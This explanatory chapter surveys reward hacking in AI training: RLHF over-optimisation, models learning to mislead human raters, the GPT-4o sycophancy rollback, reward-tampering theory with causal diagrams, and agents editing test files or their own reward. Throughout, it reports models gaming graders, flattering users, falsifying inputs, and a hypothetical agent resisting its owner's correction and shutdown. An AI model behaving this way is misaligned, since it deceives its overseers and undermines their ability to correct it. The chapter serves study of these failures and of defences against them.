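Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose motives they already knew something about. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack their rewards. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the reward-hacking one.

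The evidence on change over training comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may alter more than the beliefs it targets, and if the method finds nothing in a new model, the documents may have failed to instill those beliefs. These limitations do not easily explain a difference of 78 points, however, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that models trained by reward ignore the process that rewards them.

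This supports Demski's decision to take the counterexample seriously, but it doesn't refute Turner. The effect was small early in the run, which fits Turner's expectation that an AI develops a model of the training process late. Programming tasks with automatic tests also give the AI strong hints that something is grading it, while Turner's diamond example does not. Turner hoped that motivations formed early would keep later ones from developing. They did not in o3's case, but o3's developers were not trying to make that happen.

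It is also unclear how much safety training would help. The 33-point gap in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b suggests that a released model can have some reward-seeking, at least in coding style. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several goals that could lead a model to behave well in training, and that some related goals are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A test that looks only for an interest in the grader could miss these other goals.

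## Training on human approval

Armstrong's scoring oracle earns reward for a number that an automatic system can check later. Most of what people want from AI cannot be scored this way. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a reward. By 2023 it was the main way of preparing large language models for release, and it is still standard.

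### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters usually judge whole answers, but developers can also ask them to approve each step of a task.

Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, $r$. Nobody tells it the right score for any answer. Its scores only have to explain the raters' choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model:

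$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the raters' actual choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the fit.

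Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which in slightly different notation is

$$E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. If each of those answers were ten times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$, the drift would be log 10, or about 2.3. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on answers close to the starting model's and may score very different ones inaccurately.

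### Strengths and assumptions

RLHF protects against a badly written goal, such as the robot vacuum's dust count. A rater who watched the robot tip its bin onto the floor would prefer almost any other behaviour, and could say so without defining a clean floor. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) adds that judging behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it. RLHF also works on real systems, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used it on their main chatbots.

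Developers give up little by training on human approval, mainly because it makes models more useful, so they would pay for it even if they had no interest in safety. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in this way, and its helpfulness score rose from 44.8 to 79.2. The method has some drawbacks besides the expense of paying raters. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, and that it made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

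The protection depends on several assumptions. Raters must be able to tell good answers from bad ones. The reward model must score answers as the raters would, even answers unlike any they compared. And the trained model must behave after release as it did in training.

The reward model determines which behaviour scores highest. *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, an early essay on training with human evaluations, warns that the highest-scoring answers might exploit the raters' biases or even threaten retaliation for a low rating. An agent can therefore undermine the first assumption by persuading people and the second by writing text that the reward model misjudges.

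### The list from 2023

Casper and 31 co-authors sorted the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They called a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledged that the boundary is soft. The table gives one example of each kind.

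| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters see only part of the situation | People can be misled |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is slow and expensive | One reward function cannot represent people who disagree |
| Policy | Attackers find prompts that defeat the training | A model can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |

Human raters can be misled when they have only a partial view of what a system is doing. In one case, raters used flat images to judge whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. A second camera might fix that, but people could still be misled in other ways.

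Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth 0, so they prefer A in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model would score A about 0.4 points above B, and training would favour A, although B is always worth more.

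The list does not rank its entries by likelihood or severity, and some problems listed as tractable, such as careless mistakes by raters, now look harder. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

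This suggests that many choices reflect weak preferences, but not that 91% of labels are wrong, because a real pipeline records the original choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so hiring more raters would not simply average it out.

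Bad labels can go unnoticed. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu swapped half of them, the labels contained no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores for the selected answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

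### Over-optimisation

Even with perfect labels, a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data. As training pushes a language model towards high scores, it eventually produces answers that the reward model overrates. From then on the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at each stage.

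They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. With $d$ for the square root of the drift, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset them. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

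The next table uses illustrative values, not fitted ones: $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, and the starting model scores 0.

| Drift ($d^2$) | True quality, best-of-n | True quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
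| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

Best-of-n needs about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach its peak here, and some 200 billion to lose all its gains, so in practice the compute required limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it is also hard to predict where its peak will fall. If $\beta$ were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from a drift of 54.6 to about 106. Developers who train on real people's preferences have no gold score they can use to detect that they have passed the peak.

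One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers, but a rambling description of a tornado from a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered with 30,000 answers. The averages were much more regular. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

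The problem also occurs in some newer methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. o3 learned to act on its beliefs about its grader, so that warning may already apply.

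### Persuading the raters

Over-optimisation exploits the difference between the reward model and the raters. An agent can also exploit the difference between what raters believe and what is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, a similar model wrote programs.

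For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and a general one trained on ordinary chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training, allowing three minutes per story question and ten per program.

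| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. On the programs, it wrote tangled code that passed the raters' tests but failed others. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the resulting models misled people far less often.

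The story results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the stories at all, so the reward could not depend on whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly. With full stories and a newer base model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

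Chandna and colleagues reran only that one setting and did not repeat the study with human raters. The newer base model also accounts for part of the change. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique with a reply from Wen's team, also covers the programming task, where the code cut roughly a third of the prompts short. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common and hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it.

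The critique narrows the failure mode: the experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people when the model cannot find the right answer and its evaluator cannot check, not that ordinary RLHF does so. Those conditions were a bug in the story task, but they would be normal for an AI working on problems too hard for its raters. A separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to over 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

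The best-known case outside the laboratory began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

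Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the model had learned to win. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had described how training and testing tend to fail together when they use the same signal. The testers' unease was more independent evidence than the trial, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

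### Repairing the drift penalty

The drift penalty, the oldest fix, limits over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did so only by stopping the drift sooner. For a given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much drift is useful for a given number of comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$, the best possible improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Developers should therefore let the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which doubles the useful drift but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula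 explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

The theory assumes that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are exceedingly rare. The drift penalty can fail badly if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance that the starting model writes an answer overrated by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. For a million points, that is one answer in a trillion. Now suppose that training produces a model that writes such an answer once in every thousand and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average score rises by about 1,000 points, but its drift is only

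$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.02$$

If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same drift could add at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 0.2$ points of error to the average score. With the heavy tail, rarer and larger errors raise the average score more with even less drift, without improving the typical answer at all, so no fixed penalty strength is enough to prevent this.

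This counterexample doesn't show that real reward models have such errors, and training might never find a one-in-a-trillion answer. Capping the score would remove the unlimited gain, but the reward model would then give a good answer and an excellent one the same score if both reached the cap.

Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because raters judge the unusual answers that training has produced. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would raise the result at a drift of 54.6 from 1.48 to 3.53. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Each round also needs more work from raters.

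### Ensembles and auditors

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If three models give an answer 3, 3 and −1, a cautious developer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the disagreement. Either method helps with errors that only some of the models make, but Ono and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which training still exploited errors that every model shared. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. If the raters favoured long answers, for instance, every model may learn to favour length.

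Ono and colleagues' own fix needs only one reward model. For each answer, it calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before training switched from encouraging the answer to discouraging it. If a tiny change would be enough, the answer counts for less. In most of their tests, this method beat the others, including an ensemble.

Beigi and colleagues use an adversary instead. They train one model, the hacker, to find answers that score well for bad reasons, and a second, the auditor, to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal activity. During ordinary RLHF, the auditor estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good, and the training multiplies the reward by $A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the severity of the reduction. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees,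 and code gaming means rigging or hard-coding tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RLHF without repairs | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| With an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

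The drift penalty and the ensemble both reduce helpfulness, by between 9 and 12 points. The auditor barely reduces it, although training a hacker and an auditor takes extra computing power. Even with the auditor, code gaming is almost five times as common as before RLHF. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much more capable ones.

The auditor's formula also has a possible loophole. Suppose an honest answer scores −1 and an exploitative one −2, and the auditor gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$, their rewards become −0.9 and −0.2, so the exploitative answer gets the higher reward. Adding 10 to both scores first would make the rewards 8.1 and 0.8, which favors the honest answer. The Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons equally well with or without this shift, so developers have to choose the zero point carefully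 before using an auditor.

Auditing is also possible after training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers from before and after RLHF, reconstructs a reward that would explain the change, and breaks it down into interpretable features. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher, and the method identified features linked to reward hacking with over 90% precision. But the method needs some known examples of each kind of hacking, so it could miss a kind that nobody has seen yet.

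All these repairs except fresh comparisons deal with the reward model or the training that uses it, and none of them makes raters harder to fool. If raters prefer a convincing falsehood, an accurate reward model will reward it. *Challenges for safe AI from RL* proposes that other AI systems warn raters about manipulation, an idea shared by debate and some forms of AI feedback. This assumes that pointing out a manipulation is easier than carrying one out. Wen and colleagues' results give some reason to be cautious about automatic warnings. A detector that almost perfectly spotted a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on the code that had fooled their raters.

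## Stopping an agent from tampering with its reward

The repairs to RLHF all assume that the reward model stays as its developers left it. But a reward model is a file on a computer, and an agent that can edit the file can raise its score more easily that way than by pleasing the raters. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for designs that give an agent no incentive to tamper in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Developers can also isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences.

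The robot vacuum that jammed its dust sensor falsified the information used to calculate its reward. An agent can also change its reward function, the rule that calculates the reward from that information.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what can affect what. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

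Suppose the robot vacuum's reward comes from a program stored on the robot. A diagram of a single move needs four items: the robot's action $A$, the state of the floor afterwards $S$, the reward program afterwards $\Theta$, and the reward $R$. An arrow runs from $A$ to $S$ because the robot can clean the floor. Arrows run from both $S$ and $\Theta$ to $R$ because the program reads the state of the floor and turns it into a number. If the robot can also write to the file that holds the program, there is an arrow from $A$ to $\Theta$. The action can then affect the reward by two routes:

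$$A \to S \to R \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \to \Theta \to R$$

The designers want the robot to earn reward through its effect on the floor. It could also edit the program that computes its reward, which is a loophole because the edited program can give more reward for a floor in the same condition.

An analyst can check any other item in the same way, by following the arrows from the action to see whether the item is on a path to the reward. Rain makes the floor muddy, but no arrow leads from the action to the rain, so the robot can't use it. The robot's wheels may mark the carpet, but if no arrow leads from the marks towards the reward, the robot gains nothing by making them. It may still make them by accident.

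*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that this test is exact for diagrams with one decision. If no route runs from the decision through an item to the reward, the agent has no incentive to control that item, whatever numbers the diagram contains. If a route exists, some choice of numbers creates the incentive. In one example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A route runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. Designers can remove this route by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The separate model must not have learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed.

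A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. If the reward program already gives the maximum reward for every floor, the robot gains nothing by editing it, even though the diagram shows a route for doing so. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the analyst knowing all the arrows. Someone who doesn't realise that the robot can reach the file over Wi-Fi will leave out an arrow and miss the loophole. Still, the method needs no trained agent, so developers can use it before they build anything.

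### Judging plans by the current reward function

Developers can block the route through the program by making the file read-only. The alternative is to change what the agent maximises, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Leaving out discounting, an ordinary agent at step $k$ chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

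$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last step and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed at step $t$. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The only change is from $\Theta_t$ to $\Theta_k$. The agent predicts the state of the world at each future step but scores it with its current reward function. Its next action can't alter $\Theta_k$, which is already in place when the agent chooses.

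Suppose the vacuum has ten steps left and its program gives it 1 point for each patch of dust it removes. It can clean one patch per step, or it can spend the first step editing the program to give it 100 points per step no matter what it does. After that edit, cleaning earns it no extra points.

| First move | Reward an ordinary agent expects | Value under the current program |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 |
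| Edit the program | 900 | 0 |

The ordinary agent edits the program. The other agent cleans, because the current program gives no points for a floor that stays dirty.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational plan for any capable agent that seriously tries to maximise its reward, and that tampering gives the agent further reasons to misbehave. In the example, the agent earns 100 points for every step that the edited program keeps running. An ordinary agent would therefore also gain by hiding the edit and preventing its owner from switching it off.

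### Resistance to correction

Current-reward-function optimisation leads an agent to protect its reward function even when that function is wrong. Suppose a baby is asleep, and the owner will arrive after the second step to install a new program that gives 1 point for each quiet step. The robot can clean until the owner comes, or it can spend the first step locking the door and then clean for the other nine. Under the current program, letting the owner in is worth only 2 points, because the robot will stop cleaning once it has the new program. Locking the door is worth 9 points, so the robot locks it.

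Everitt and colleagues call this agent TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency) because it takes into account that its goals may change. Their alternative, the TI-ignoring agent, plans as if it will follow the current program to the end. It values letting the owner in at 10 points and locking the door at 9, so it leaves the door open. When the update arrives, it follows the new program. The idea comes from work on agents that accept interruption.

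The TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour, and the same mistake weakens its protection against tampering. It values cleaning at 10 points and editing the program at 9, because it expects to clean for nine steps after the edit. If editing took no time, the two would tie, and the agent would have no reason to avoid an accidental edit. Designers have to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it.

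Both versions need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them of its willingness to cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed. For a TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts.

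### Learning what the user wants

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that do prepare. One is direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intends. It can't observe this function, so it treats everything the user tells it as evidence about it. Falsifying the evidence would only make the agent worse at achieving its goal. Under assumptions much like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

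That can still go badly, since an agent might interrogate its user by force. The design also depends on how much the agent trusts its evidence, which the designer has to specify. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never sees the intended reward. For example, an agent might start out 95% sure that its user wants rocks and only 5% sure that the user wants diamonds. The user then asks for diamonds, and the agent believes that such requests are right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diamonds rises to

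$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

so the agent goes on collecting rocks. If the designer got either number wrong, the agent may ignore a correction that it should have accepted.

The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designers choose a harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent then maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed that policy. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the real user, for the same reason that the scoring oracle gains nothing by influencing people who read its answers. However, the agent must predict how the user would have behaved, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case. Both designs can also take a lot of computing power.

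Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The table gives the best policy for each agent, which Everitt and colleagues worked out by reasoning rather than by training the agents.

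| Agent | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Set both payments to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Make no effort to avoid the user, and collect diamonds after the correction |
| Direct learning | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Predict the correction and collect diamonds |

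An agent can combine the designs by learning from its user while also being TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that the user can switch the learning off if it goes wrong. But somebody still has to supply good information about the goal. If the user never corrects the mistake, the TI-ignoring agent will collect rocks indefinitely.

### Falsified inputs

In another version of the grid world, the reward function's only input is the view from the agent's camera, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It can now increase its reward by changing what the camera shows. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function already rewards pictures of diamonds. An agent that needs its camera to navigate has some reason to keep the lens clear, but it loses that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

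One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, the designer can reward only that sequence. In the example, the agent earns reward if it steps up, steps right and stops. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this mostly shows that a solution is possible, since a designer who knows the right sequence could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success by any method that doesn't involve tampering.

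The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens needs to know that they are pictures to predict well what it will see once they come off. If the reward depends on that belief, the agent gets no reward for the pictures.

For this to work, observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has completed the task, or its beliefs will contain nothing useful. The agent must also have no incentive to alter its own predictive model, which Everitt and colleagues achieve by making it TI-ignoring about changes to the model. And the reward function must match the way the model represents beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function designed for the first would reward the wrong beliefs in the second. In a large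 neural network, nobody knows in advance where such numbers are or how to read them. The search for an honest "reporter" for the diamond vault was an attempt to solve this problem.

### A version for trained agents

For years there was no practical test of current-reward-function optimisation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents one for agents that learn from stored experience. When a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of future reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

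The tests used four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In the tested version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the apparent reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary agents learned to exploit flaws like this in the reward, while agents with the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the agent's estimates are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$.

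That is good evidence that the principle can work in training, but the researchers had to help the agents. The agents first needed data free of hacking, or their estimates would have favoured the hack from the start. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions with the hack removed, which they could build only because they knew what the hack was. For the robots, data from random behaviour was enough, since it rarely triggered the hack. In the one grid world where the agent could falsify its own observations, the researchers supplied an accurate model of the world for scoring the copies, but a real designer would seldom have such a model.

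### Language models that edit their reward

All these remedies change how an agent values its plans or its experience, and it isn't obvious where to build them into a language model. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) points out that some of its tools need access to an explicit model of the environment, which many trained agents lack. A language model's reward function is usually part of the training software, and the model doesn't have to use it to generate text. The later analysis also covers only the objective that designers set and doesn't address whether training produces an agent that pursues it.

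A model can tamper without planning to. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and never reasons about reward. If skipping tests raised the reward in training, training strengthened the habit. The diagrams are still useful in this case, because training can reinforce tampering through a route that runs from the model's actions through the reward function to the reward. o3's sensitivity to its grader suggests that some models are closer to the planners in the diagrams.

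In the best-known early experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery, then gave the models a chance to edit their own reward. Some did, although no earlier task had trained them to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that this happened in fewer than 1% of runs and that standard countermeasures did not eliminate it. They rated the overall evidence on reward hacking, from this study and one other, "weakly plausible", partly because nobody had confirmed that such behaviour arises under natural conditions. Their review covered systems available up to mid-2025.

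A later paper, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), deliberately gave two small models control over their reward by letting them grade their own work and using the grade as the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence news summaries under this setup, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the true score of its summaries was about 0.05. The same model reached a true score of about 0.20 when that score was the reward. In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. It then overestimated its summaries' scores by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Separating the grade from the reward therefore reduced the overestimate by about 40%, and Africa and Ting attribute the rest to ordinary overconfidence.

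Language models can also get higher scores from false inputs. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models in a grid world where a bucket makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points for tomatoes that looked watered but only 3.41 for tomatoes it had really watered. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both figures were 5.01. The prompts did not explain the task, so GPT-5-mini may not have understood what the bucket did, and the gap doesn't show that it meant to deceive anyone.

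Agents have also tampered with their reward in more ordinary training. *LEGO-RL* (August 2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the developers added defences. This was tampering because the tests determined the reward, and the agents did it without first being trained to flatter. Agents also looked through the project's version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, which was reward hacking but not tampering, because the tests still measured the code correctly.

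To stop agents from editing tests, the developers withheld the tests until grading and reversed any changes to test files. The drawback is that an agent can't use those tests to check its own work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies models that replace test checks with harmless print statements, acknowledges that restricting access is generally simpler than altering a model's internal representations.

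For current coding agents, restricting access to the scorer is probably the better first choice, since it doesn't depend on how the agent plans. It fails if the agent finds another way to reach the scorer. Everitt and colleagues raised this as a concern about future systems, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got past one such restriction.

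## Making an agent indifferent to being switched off

The robot vacuum locked its door because its owner's new program would have ended its cleaning. It has the same reason to keep its owner away from its off switch. If it expects 10 more points from cleaning and none once it is off, preventing the shutdown is worth up to 10 points, even though nobody rewarded it for surviving. Almost any goal that takes time to achieve creates the same incentive.

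*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) advises removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown rather than relying on a penalty for resistance. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

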